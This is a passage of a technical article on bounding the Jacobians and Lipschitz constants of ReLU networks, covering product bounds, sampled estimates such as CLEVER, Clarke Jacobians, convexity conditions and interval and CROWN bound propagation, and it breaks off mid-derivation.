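# Bounding the Jacobians of neural networks, and what the bounds say about Lipschitz constants

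## Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and the two simplest estimates

The Lipschitz constant of a function measures how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the constant is 3, the outputs for any two inputs are at most 3 times as far apart as the inputs, so inputs 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.3 apart. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. About ten years later, he used it as a condition for a differential equation to have a unique solution.

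Interest in the Lipschitz constants of neural networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), which described adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that produce large changes in a network's output. A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot react so strongly, and anyone who knows the constant can calculate a distance within which no change to the input alters a classifier's answer. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) mentions other uses in training image generators, which became more stable once researchers limited each layer's constant, and in theoretical bounds on how well a network will do on new data. Control engineers want the constant when they replace a slow but trusted controller with a fast network that imitates it.

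### Networks, norms and constants

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Write h_0 = x for the input, a vector of numbers. Layer i multiplies the vector from the layer before by a weight matrix W_i, adds a bias vector b_i and applies an activation function:

z_i = W_i h_(i-1) + b_i

h_i = relu(z_i)

The entries of z_i are the pre-activations. The activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one entry of z_i together with its activation. The last layer, layer n, has no activation, so the output is f(x) = z_n. After training, the weights and biases are fixed and are the same for every input.

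The distance between two vectors depends on the choice of norm. The maximum norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry of v, and it suits questions such as what happens if every pixel of an image may shift by one grey level. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Once the norm is settled, the Lipschitz constant of f on a set X of inputs is the smallest L for which

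‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X.

The constant is global if X contains every possible input, and local if X is a specified region, such as all images within a certain distance of one photograph. A local constant never exceeds the global one and can be far smaller. The literature uses the term more loosely. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) calls any L that satisfies the inequality a local Lipschitz constant and then looks for a small one. It is clearer to keep the name for the smallest L and call any larger value an upper bound.

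Feedforward networks built from standard layers always have a finite global Lipschitz constant, but attention layers, the central component of language models, do not. They multiply the input by itself, so the output changes faster and faster as the input grows. On a bounded region, their Lipschitz constant is finite. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects several upper bounds for this case, all of which grow with the sequence length or the input size.

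For a single matrix the constant has an exact formula. The induced norm of a matrix A is the most that A can stretch a vector:

‖A‖ = the largest value of ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖ over all vectors v other than zero.

With the maximum norm, this is the largest row sum of absolute values:

‖A‖∞ = max over rows i of (|A_i1| + |A_i2| + ...).

To see why, take a vector v whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. Entry i of Av is the sum of the products A_ij v_j over j, which cannot exceed the sum of |A_ij| over j. Setting each v_j to the sign of A_ij reaches that limit. With the Euclidean norm, the induced norm is the largest singular value of A, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. A layer that computes Wx + b without an activation has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖, because the bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted.

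### The Jacobian as a product

The Jacobian of a network is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the partial derivative of output j with respect to input k. On a convex region, the network's Lipschitz constant equals the largest induced norm of the Jacobian over that region, so an upper bound on that norm also bounds the constant.

The chain rule gives the Jacobian of a ReLU network as a product:

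J(x) = W_n D_(n-1) W_(n-1) ... D_1 W_1

Each D_i is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. Its diagonal entry is 1 for each neuron with a positive pre-activation and 0 for each neuron with a negative one. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so that case requires separate treatment. We can also compute the product starting from the output. Let J_i be the derivative of the output with respect to h_(i-1). Then J_n = W_n, each earlier matrix follows from J_i = J_(i+1) D_i W_i, and J_1 is the full Jacobian.

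The weight matrices in this product are the same for every x, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, all the uncertainty about the Jacobian comes from the slopes. Finding the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network means finding which patterns of zeros and ones occur in the region and how large the product is for each. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 2 to the power of 1,000 conceivable patterns, and Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard in general, which is why estimates are needed.

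### An example network

A network with one input and four hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Let x run from −1 to 1, and let

a = relu(x), b = relu(x + 0.5)

f(x) = relu(2a − 2b + 0.5) + relu(−a + b + 2)

In the notation above, W_1 is a column with the entries 1 and 1, W_2 has the rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1), and W_3 is the row (1, 1). Write s_a and s_b for the slopes of the two neurons in the first layer, and s_c and s_d for those in the second. Multiplying out the chain rule gives

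J = (s_a − s_b)(2 s_c − s_d).

Four patterns of slopes occur between −1 and 1:

| Range of x | s_a, s_b | s_c, s_d | Slope of f | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 to −0.25 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | −1 | 2 − x |
| −0.25 to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | +1 | 2.5 + x |
| 0 to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

The graph is a flat line at height 2.5 with a V-shaped notch that reaches its lowest point, 2.25, at x = −0.25. The steepest slope is 1 in absolute value, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. On the smaller region from 0.1 to 0.9, the function is flat, so the local constant is 0.

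Some of the sixteen conceivable patterns would make the slope 2 or −2. They require s_d = 0, which means that the pre-activation −a + b + 2 is negative. But b − a is always between 0 and 0.5, so the pre-activation is between 2 and 2.5. A method that cannot rule out s_d = 0 has to allow for a slope of 2.

### The product bound

The simplest upper bound skips the slopes altogether. It rests on a rule for functions applied one after the other. If g and f have Lipschitz constants Lip(g) and Lip(f), then

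‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ Lip(g) ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(g) Lip(f) ‖x − y‖,

so the constant of the combined function is at most Lip(g) × Lip(f). A network alternates weight matrices, with constants ‖W_i‖, and ReLUs, with constant 1, since a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Applying the rule layer by layer gives the product bound:

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W_n‖ × ‖W_(n-1)‖ × ... × ‖W_1‖

The largest row sums in the example network are 1 for W_1, 4 for W_2 and 2 for W_3, so the bound in the maximum norm is 1 × 4 × 2 = 8, while the true constant is 1.

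The factor of eight comes from the second and third layers. Between −0.5 and −0.25, a small increase t in x leaves a unchanged and raises b by t. The second layer turns the change (0, t) into (−2t, t), which doubles its maximum norm, while ‖W_2‖ allows for a factor of 4. Reaching that factor would require a and b to move in opposite directions, but neither ever falls as x rises. The last layer adds −2t and t to give −t, which is half the size of the larger entry, while ‖W_3‖ allows for a doubling. The actual factors are 1, 2 and ½. Each norm in the product describes the worst change in input for its own layer, which the previous layer may never produce.

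Changing the norm does not fix this. The example has a single input and a single output, so its constant is 1 in both norms, but the Euclidean product is √2 × √10 × √2, or about 6.3. The bound also does not depend on the biases or the region, so it is still 8 between 0.1 and 0.9, where the output is constant.

The product bound is also the oldest upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant that Virmaux and Scaman know of. It comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who computed the norm of each layer of an image classifier and described the result as a conservative measure of the network's instability. They also suggested penalising these norms during training. For ordinary trained networks, Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as very loose, and Brau and colleagues describe it as overly pessimistic.

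This estimate is still used because it takes little compute and is easy to extend. Other activation functions only require their own Lipschitz constants, which Luo and colleagues tabulate: 1 for the hyperbolic tangent, ¼ for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Earlier papers used 1 for the sigmoid, which is a valid upper bound but four times too large. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of a smaller network φ, has a constant of at most 1 + Lip(φ). For a network with arbitrary skip connections, Luo and colleagues prove that multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding up the products gives an upper bound, though it becomes loose when there are many paths.

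Computing the largest singular value of a big matrix exactly takes a lot of computation, so most implementations estimate it with power iteration, which multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ in turn until it settles on the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so if the iteration stops early, the product of the estimates can be smaller than the true product and is then not a guaranteed bound. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) avoids this problem for layers whose weight matrix repeats one row in shifted form, by using a Fourier transform to find the largest singular value exactly with almost no extra computation.

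In 2026 the product bound is mostly used as a design rule. An engineer sets a maximum constant in advance and constrains the layers during training so that the network stays within it. According to Brau and colleagues, the most common design limits every layer to a constant of 1, so the whole network's constant is at most 1. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) similarly prescribes a global limit for networks that serve as stability proofs for a controller.

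Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, applies the rule to a world model, a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. After every training update, Younger divides each weight matrix W by max(1, ‖W‖₂/c), which reduces the matrix's norm to c if it is larger and otherwise leaves the matrix unchanged. The product of these limits then bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The planner uses linear approximations of the model, so it also requires a limit on how quickly the Jacobian changes with its input, which Younger derives from the layer limits and the smoothness of the activation functions. The planning algorithm converged more often on models with these limits than on models without them.

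### Sampling, and the CLEVER score

The second simple estimate requires no knowledge of the weights. It is the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over many pairs of inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Wood and Zhang for this approach. A variant takes the largest norm of the Jacobian over many single points. None of these values can exceed the Lipschitz constant, so both estimates are lower bounds.

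The quality of a lower bound depends on where the samples fall. In the example network, a gradient sample at x = 0.5 returns 0. The pair −0.5 and 0 also returns 0, even though the whole notch lies between them, because f equals 2.5 at both points. The pair −0.4 and 0.1 returns 0.2. If points are drawn evenly from −1 to 1, one in four lands on a sloping part, and ten points all miss with a probability of about 6%. This is harmless with one input, but if the steep part of a function with ten inputs covered a quarter of the range along each of them, it would fill less than a millionth of the volume, and networks that process images have thousands of inputs. An optimiser that climbs towards larger gradients can help with smooth functions, and Luo and colleagues used one to check their table of activation functions. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant between corners, so the optimiser has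 no direction to follow there.

Underestimating the Lipschitz constant undermines a safety guarantee, because it makes the supposedly safe distance around an input too large.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) sought a better estimate through statistics and proposed a score named CLEVER, for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival class, and its largest gradient norm near an input limits how quickly it can shrink. CLEVER samples points around the input in batches and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. A theorem from extreme value statistics restricts the limiting distribution of such maxima to three families, one of which, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end point. CLEVER fits this distribution to the recorded maxima and uses the fitted end point as its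 estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, which can therefore exceed every gradient norm in the sample. The score is the margin divided by this estimate.

Weng and colleagues ran a standard goodness-of-fit test on images from several data sets and network architectures. The test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution for close to 100% of the images. This supports the curve as a description of the sampled gradients, but it does not rule out a steep region so small that no sample landed in it. The theorem also requires the maxima to approach a smooth limiting curve, which they may not do. In the example network, the gradient norm is either 0 or 1, so the batch maxima concentrate at 1 and there is no curve to fit.

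Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that this can fail badly, using a staircase function with 255 steps per unit. Inserting the function into a network reduces the network's precision to 8 bits and barely changes its behavior, but makes its gradient zero nearly everywhere. Replacing the jumps between steps with steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz, but the problem remains. If the ramps take up a thousandth of the interval, the slope is 1,000 on them and zero elsewhere, so narrowing the ramps raises the true constant while lowering the chance that a sample lands on one. CLEVER then rates the network as very robust, without any warning. Goodfellow allowed that a user who knows about such effects and removes them may still get reasonable estimates, but considered the effects hard to detect, since ordinary rounding in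 a computer can also cause them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this a soundness problem. The assessment has not changed much since. Luo and colleagues write that CLEVER's estimates are often close but come with no formal certificate.

Engineers still sample when they have nothing better, sometimes next to a product bound in the same calculation. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trained a network to imitate a controller for a chemical reactor. The original controller solves an optimisation problem at every step and takes about 21 milliseconds on average; the network takes 0.6. To guarantee that the two never differ by more than 0.05, they first made sure that the difference is at most 0.01 at every training point. Between training points it can grow no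 faster than the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. For the network they prescribed a product bound of 3.5 and rescaled the weights after each training step to keep to it, ending at 3.4999. For the original controller they computed finite differences at 10,000 points, and the largest came to 3.1531. Every state therefore needs a training point within

(0.05 − 0.01) / (3.1531 + 3.5) ≈ 0.006,

and covering the reactor's four-dimensional range of states this densely took 6,417,883 training points.

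The 3.5 is a guaranteed upper bound, but the 3.1531 is a lower bound used where the proof requires an upper one. If the controller's true constant were twice as large, the training points would have to be closer together, and the same guarantee would require nearly five times as many. In simulation, the network's largest error over 16,000 evaluations was below 0.001, but those evaluations are also samples and don't guarantee that the error is as small elsewhere.

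## When the largest Jacobian norm equals the Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant on an open convex region equals the supremum of its Jacobian norm there, which is the smallest number that no Jacobian norm in the region exceeds. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. It is open if every point in it can move a small distance in any direction without leaving the region, so a box without its boundary is open.

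### The proof for smooth functions

Suppose f is continuously differentiable on an open convex region X. Let L be its Lipschitz constant on X and S the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over X.

To show that L ≤ S, take any two points x and y in X. Because X is convex, the point x + t(y − x) stays in X as t runs from 0 to 1. Along the way, f changes at the rate J(x + t(y − x))(y − x), and adding up these changes gives

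f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt.

The norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm, and the integrand's norm is at most S ‖y − x‖, so ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ S ‖y − x‖. This is the Lipschitz inequality with constant S, so L ≤ S.

To show that S ≤ L, take one point z in X and a vector v of norm 1. Because X is open, z + tv lies in X for small positive t, so

‖f(z + tv) − f(z)‖ / t ≤ L.

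As t shrinks to zero, the left side approaches ‖J(z)v‖, so ‖J(z)v‖ ≤ L. This holds for every v of norm 1, so ‖J(z)‖ ≤ L for every z, and therefore S ≤ L.

The first half of the proof uses a bound on the Jacobian norm at every point of the segment, so an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant requires such a bound over the whole region. The second half uses only one point and does not need convexity, so the Jacobian norm at any sampled point is a lower bound on the constant. Both halves work for any norms on the inputs and outputs, even different ones, as long as the Jacobian norm is the one induced by that pair.

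### ReLU networks and the Clarke Jacobian

A ReLU network has kinks, where the Jacobian does not exist. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function on an open set is differentiable at almost every point, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume. Heinonen proves this in *Lectures on Lipschitz Analysis*, starting from Lebesgue's result for functions of one variable. Applying that result along lines shows that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere. Heinonen then shows that, for any chosen direction, they give the correct slope almost everywhere. Finally, he applies this to a countable set of directions that comes arbitrarily close to every other direction, and uses the Lipschitz condition to extend the result to the directions in between.

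The integral above can fail to exist even though the non-differentiable points have zero volume, because a segment also has zero volume and may lie entirely along a kink. For example, relu(x₁ − x₂) has no Jacobian anywhere on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Clarke (1976), in *On the Inverse Function Theorem*, avoided this problem by moving the segment slightly sideways. For almost every such shift, the function is differentiable at almost every point of the new segment, so the integral exists. The shift can be arbitrarily small and f is continuous, so the resulting inequality also holds for the original end points. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over only the points where f is differentiable.

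The same paper defines a substitute for the Jacobian at a kink, which Clarke needed to state when a function with kinks has a Lipschitz inverse. The substitute at x is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the matrices that the Jacobians converge to along sequences of points approaching x where f is differentiable. This set is now called the Clarke Jacobian and written ∂f(x). For the ReLU at zero, the nearby slopes are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval from 0 to 1. Where f is continuously differentiable, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

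Clarke's example with two inputs and two outputs is

f(x, y) = (|x| + y, 2x + |y|).

There are four different Jacobians around the origin, one for each quadrant. Their convex hull contains every matrix with the rows (s, 1) and (2, t), where s and t lie between −1 and 1. In the maximum norm, each of the four Jacobians has norm 3, while the average with s = t = 0 has norm 2. An average can never have a larger norm than the largest of the matrices it combines, since

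‖λA + (1 − λ)B‖ ≤ λ‖A‖ + (1 − λ)‖B‖ for λ between 0 and 1.

Including the kinks therefore leaves the supremum unchanged. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, turned this into a theorem for vector-valued functions and arbitrary norms:

Lip(f) = the supremum of ‖M‖ over all matrices M in ∂f(x) and all x in X.

Earlier work on Lipschitz constants had relied on a version of the theorem for smooth functions with a single output, which excludes ReLU classifiers because they are not smooth and have several outputs. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, point out that the theorem lets an algorithm ignore the non-differentiable points. They also write that the Clarke Jacobian has only one member wherever f is differentiable, which is true of ReLU networks but not of every function. For example, the derivative of x² sin(1/x)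 at zero is 0, but the slopes nearby keep swinging between values close to −1 and 1, so the Clarke Jacobian at zero is the whole interval from −1 to 1. The theorem still holds, because those slopes belong to points in the region.

For a piecewise linear network, the supremum is a maximum over finitely many matrices. The region splits into polyhedra, on each of which f(x) = T_i x + t_i, and Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, states the result as

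Lip(f) = max over i of ‖T_i‖.

On a convex region, this also has a short proof that doesn't use Rademacher's theorem. The segment from x to y crosses finitely many polyhedra. Within polyhedron i, the output moves by at most ‖T_i‖ times the length of the segment inside it, and these lengths add up to ‖y − x‖. The formula also covers max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a group, and GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values in each group. Exact algorithms search these linear pieces.

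The theorem is about open regions, but most applications use closed ones, such as all images at most a fixed distance from a photograph. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the constant on an open set and then works with a closed ball. Adding the boundary does not change the Lipschitz constant, because f is continuous. It can change the supremum, because the Clarke Jacobian at a boundary point also reflects slopes outside the region. On the closed interval from 0 to 1, the example network is flat, so its local constant is 0. Its slope just to the left of zero is 1, so the Clarke Jacobian at zero is the interval from 0 to 1 and the supremum is 1. This is still a valid upper bound, and leaving out the boundary points restores equality.

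### Why the region has to be convex

Consider the function

g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

The function g is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 after that. Let X consist of the two intervals from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2, without their end points. The derivative of g is zero everywhere in X, because g rises only in the gap between the intervals. But for a small positive number e, the points −e and 1 + e are both in X, they are 1 + 2e apart, and their outputs differ by 1. The ratio of output difference to distance approaches 1 as e shrinks, so the Lipschitz constant on X is 1, although the largest Jacobian norm is 0.

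X is an open set, so the theorem is false if "open" is the only condition on the region. Jordan and Dimakis, Shi and colleagues, and Splittgerber all state it for an open set, and Bhowmick and colleagues state it for an "open domain". Jordan and Dimakis use convexity of the region in their proof without mentioning it. They integrate along the segment from x to y and then replace the derivatives on the segment by their supremum over X, which is valid only if the segment lies in X. Luo and colleagues do state that the region must be convex when they give the equality for smooth functions with one output. Their version for the Clarke Jacobian requires the function itself to be convex, but the proof does not need this and few networks are convex.

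The omission has done little harm, because the algorithms in these papers work on boxes, balls and polytopes, which are all convex. It would matter to someone who computed a local constant around each of a hundred photographs and used the largest as the constant for the whole collection. The outputs for two inputs near different photographs may differ by far more than that constant times the distance between the inputs. A valid alternative is to bound the Jacobian on a single box that contains all the photographs and the gaps between them.

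The Lipschitz constant can also exceed the largest Jacobian norm on a region that is in one piece. Heinonen's example is a map on the plane with a slit along the negative horizontal axis. The map halves each point's angle and keeps its distance from the origin. Near any point in the region, it doesn't increase distances. But two points just above and just below the slit, both at distance r from the origin, end up almost 2r apart, however close they were. Heinonen also shows that if every two points can be joined by a path inside the region that is at most C times as long as the straight line between them, then a local bound of L implies a Lipschitz constant of at most C × L. In the Euclidean norm, C is 1 for a convex region and √2 for an L-shaped one. For the slit plane and the pair of intervals, no finite C exists.

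### The chain rule at kinks

The theorem refers to the Clarke Jacobian, but software computes derivatives with the chain rule, and the two can disagree when a pre-activation is exactly zero. The standard example is

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

The derivative is 1 everywhere. Let s₁ and s₂ be the slopes of the two ReLUs. The chain rule gives s₁ + s₂, because the two minus signs cancel. This is 1 + 0 for positive x and 0 + 1 for negative x, both of which are correct. At zero, the software has to choose a slope for each ReLU.

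Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, found that TensorFlow and PyTorch both set the slope s of relu at 0 to 0. At x = 0, the libraries therefore return a derivative of 0 for relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x and so has derivative 1. For 10x − 9(relu(x) − relu(−x)), which also equals x, they return 10. If s were ½, both results would be correct. But for relu(relu(x)) − relu(−x), which equals x too, the chain rule gives s² + s, and this is 1 only if s is about 0.618, so no single choice of s works for every program. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) explains more generally that at non-smooth points, the output of automatic differentiation depends on how the program represents the function and need not belong to the Clarke Jacobian.

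A sampled norm computed by software can therefore exceed the Lipschitz constant, as the 10 does, and then it is not a lower bound. The norm is safe to use if no pre-activation is exactly zero. Checking only that the function is differentiable at the sampled point is not enough, since the function x is differentiable at zero. Splittgerber, who uses sampled norms as a starting point for an exact algorithm, notes that a random point hits a kink with probability zero in theory and very rarely in floating-point arithmetic. A regular grid needs more care, since in the example network a grid from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25 lands on all three kinks.

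Methods for upper bounds avoid choosing a single slope for a ReLU whose pre-activation is zero by allowing any slope from 0 to 1 and considering all the resulting products. For relu(x) − relu(−x) at zero, s₁ + s₂ then ranges from 0 to 2, although the Clarke Jacobian contains only 1.

The bound remains sound because this larger set includes the Jacobian of every linear region that touches a point x. Each region has its own pattern of zeros and ones as slopes. Near x, neurons with a nonzero pre-activation at x keep the same slope, and the others have slope 0 or 1, so each region's Jacobian is one of the products. The Clarke Jacobian consists of averages of these Jacobians, and an average's norm cannot exceed the largest norm among them.

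A more general theory, which also covers other activation functions, uses conservative Jacobians, set-valued derivatives that satisfy a chain rule along curves. According to *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022), multiplying members of the conservative Jacobians of two functions gives members of a conservative Jacobian of their composition. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (2021) proves that the Clarke Jacobian is the smallest conservative Jacobian whose values are convex sets. The convex hull of the chain-rule products therefore contains the Clarke Jacobian.

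The drawback is a looser bound. For relu(x) − relu(−x), the chain-rule set gives an upper bound of 2 on every region that contains zero, however small. One ReLU turns on at the same input where the other turns off, but the chain-rule set lets their slopes vary independently. Dividing the region at zero gives a bound of 1, because the slopes are fixed on each side.

### General position

Jordan and Dimakis give a condition, called general position, under which the chain rule does not increase the largest norm. It concerns the set of inputs at which each neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. In a network with two inputs, this set is usually a line with bends in it, and the condition requires that two such lines meet only at isolated points and that three never meet at the same point. With d inputs, the set where any k pre-activations are all zero must be a finite collection of flat pieces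 of dimension d − k, and must be empty if k > d. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) violates the condition because it has one input and both of its pre-activations are zero at x = 0. The example network satisfies it because its kinks lie at three different inputs.

In general position, a point where exactly k neurons are zero touches 2^k linear regions, one for each way of setting those neurons' slopes to 0 or 1. Each chain-rule product with these slopes is the Jacobian of one of the regions. Slopes between 0 and 1 only produce averages of these Jacobians, because the product is linear in each slope separately, so they can't increase the largest norm. The largest norm among the chain-rule products is therefore the Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis state that the set of products and the Clarke Jacobian are identical. Only their convex hulls are identical, since multiplying slopes from different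 layers can leave gaps in the set of products, but the largest norm is the same. Shi and colleagues also treat every chain-rule product as a member of the Clarke Jacobian. This can be wrong without general position, but an upper bound only requires the products to include every member of the Clarke Jacobian.

Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost all networks are in general position. The exceptions have measure zero among all possible weights and biases, so a small random change to the parameters puts a network in general position with probability 1. The change may also alter the Lipschitz constant. For a small positive e, the function relu(x + e) − relu(−x) stays within e of x, but its slope between −e and 0 is 2. The bound of 2 was loose for the original network and is exact for this one. A shift in the other direction, to relu(x − e) − relu(−x), produces a flat stretch instead, and the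 constant stays at 1.

Design choices can also make the exceptions common. In a network without biases, every pre-activation is zero when the input is zero, so the network cannot be in general position if it has more hidden neurons than inputs.

### From a sampled norm to a guaranteed bound

Over a whole region, bound propagation relaxes the slopes further. It first computes limits on every pre-activation. A neuron whose limits are both positive gets slope 1, and one whose limits are both negative gets slope 0. Each unstable neuron, whose limits straddle zero, may have any slope from 0 to 1, independently of the input and of the other neurons. The products of these slopes with the weight matrices form a relaxed set of Jacobians. Many methods then keep only a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the Jacobian. Let B be the matrix that holds the largest absolute value each entry can take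 within its limits. On an open convex region,

‖J(x)‖ ≤ Lip(f) ≤ the supremum of ‖M‖ over the relaxed set ≤ ‖B‖.

The first inequality holds for any x in the region at which f is differentiable. The gap can be small or large. Splittgerber evaluated the Jacobian at five million grid points for two networks trained to predict wine quality from 11 measurements. For a ReLU network with two layers of 12 neurons, the largest norm on the grid was 1.677, and the exact Lipschitz constant was 1.74. For a GroupSort network with two layers of 24 neurons, the largest norm on the grid was 1.629, but the exact constant was 4.23. In 11 dimensions, a grid of five million points has only about four values per input.

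Whether the second inequality is an equality depends on the pre-activation limits. In the example network, the supremum is 1, the true Lipschitz constant, if the limits are tight enough to establish that the fourth neuron's slope, s_d, is 1. Otherwise the supremum is 2.

The last inequality holds for the maximum and Euclidean norms because replacing a matrix's entries with upper bounds on their absolute values cannot reduce either induced norm. This step loses nothing when the network has one input and one output, as in the example network, but it can loosen the bound when there are more inputs. For example, the larger of x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂), and its Jacobian is (s, 1 − s), where s is the slope of the ReLU. In the maximum norm, this row has norm 1 for every s from 0 to 1, but each entry can separately reach 1, so B is (1, 1) and the bound is 2.

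## How bound propagation puts limits on every neuron

A Jacobian bound starts with limits on the pre-activations, because these limits determine which slopes stay free. To fix s_d at 1 in the example network, we have to show that the fourth neuron's pre-activation, −a + b + 2, is positive for every x from −1 to 1. Any guaranteed lower limit above 0 is enough, so 0.01 would work even though the true minimum is 2.

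### Interval propagation

The cheapest way to obtain such limits is to pass a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network. Suppose the entries of h_(i-1) lie between the entries of two vectors p and q. A positive weight gives its smallest product at the lower limit and a negative weight at the upper limit, so

l_i = W_i⁺ p + W_i⁻ q + b_i

u_i = W_i⁺ q + W_i⁻ p + b_i,

where W_i⁺ keeps the positive entries of W_i and replaces the others with zero, and W_i⁻ does the same for the negative entries. The ReLU never decreases, so the entries of h_i lie between relu(l_i) and relu(u_i), and these are the limits for the next layer.

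Bound propagation also works for other activation functions, as long as each has a guaranteed range on each interval. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) applies the same two formulas to networks with polynomial activations. It writes each polynomial in a form whose smallest and largest coefficients bound its values.

In the example network, the first layer's pre-activations are x and x + 0.5, with limits [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 1.5], so both neurons are unstable. After the ReLUs, a lies in [0, 1] and b in [0, 1.5]. The second layer's limits are

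2a − 2b + 0.5: from 0 − 3 + 0.5 = −2.5 to 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5

−a + b + 2: from −1 + 0 + 2 = 1 to 0 + 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

The third neuron is unstable and the fourth is always active, so s_d = 1.

The true ranges are much smaller, [−0.5, 0.5] and [2, 2.5]. To reach −2.5, the third neuron would need a = 0 and b = 1.5 at the same time. But b is 1.5 only at x = 1, where a is 1. An interval bound includes only the range of each number, not the fact that a and b depend on the same x.

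Interval propagation can leave a neuron unstable even when its pre-activation is constant. On the smaller region from 0.1 to 0.9, both first-layer neurons are active, so the pre-activation is 2a − 2b + 0.5 = 2x − 2(x + 0.5) + 0.5 = −0.5 for every x. Interval propagation returns [−2.1, 1.1], which contains both signs.

The errors build up from layer to layer. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tried to certify a normally trained transformer that classifies sentiment. It was correct on 82.0% of the test sentences. When an adversary could replace one word with a synonym, propagating intervals certified only 0.6% of the sentences as correctly classified, while propagating linear functions certified 65.0%. For a normally trained LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, none of the methods they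 tried certified even 1%.

### Two lines around a ReLU

Linear propagation tracks how each quantity depends on the others. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). The DeepPoly method performs the same analysis.

CROWN puts one line above each activation function and one below it. For a stable ReLU, both lines coincide with the function, which is z or 0 over the whole interval. For an unstable ReLU with l < 0 < u, the lines are

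αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and lies above the graph because the ReLU is convex. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin and never rises above the graph, because αz is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z. The upper line and the two halves of the ReLU's graph enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

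The upper line is fixed, but the lower slope α is a free choice. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is

(α l² + (1 − α) u²) / 2,

which is smallest at α = 1 if u is at least |l| and at α = 0 otherwise. CROWN uses this rule. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang, Weng and colleagues compared the two on image classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer. The distance within which CROWN could guarantee an unchanged answer was 19% to 26% larger on average, at roughly twice the computing time.

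Smooth activation functions work similarly. Where the hyperbolic tangent curves downwards, for example, a tangent line lies above it and the line between the end points lies below it.

### Substituting from the output back to the input

To find an upper limit for 2a − 2b + 0.5 in the example network, we replace a with its upper line and b with its lower line. We use the upper line for a because its coefficient is positive, so a larger a makes the expression larger. We use the lower line for b because its coefficient is negative, so a smaller b makes the expression larger. For a lower limit, we use a's lower line and b's upper line.

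CROWN's rule sets α = 1 for both neurons, because u is at least |l| for each. The lines are

x ≤ a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

x + 0.5 ≤ b ≤ 0.75x + 0.75.

Substituting them gives

2a − 2b + 0.5 ≤ 2(0.5x + 0.5) − 2(x + 0.5) + 0.5 = −x + 0.5

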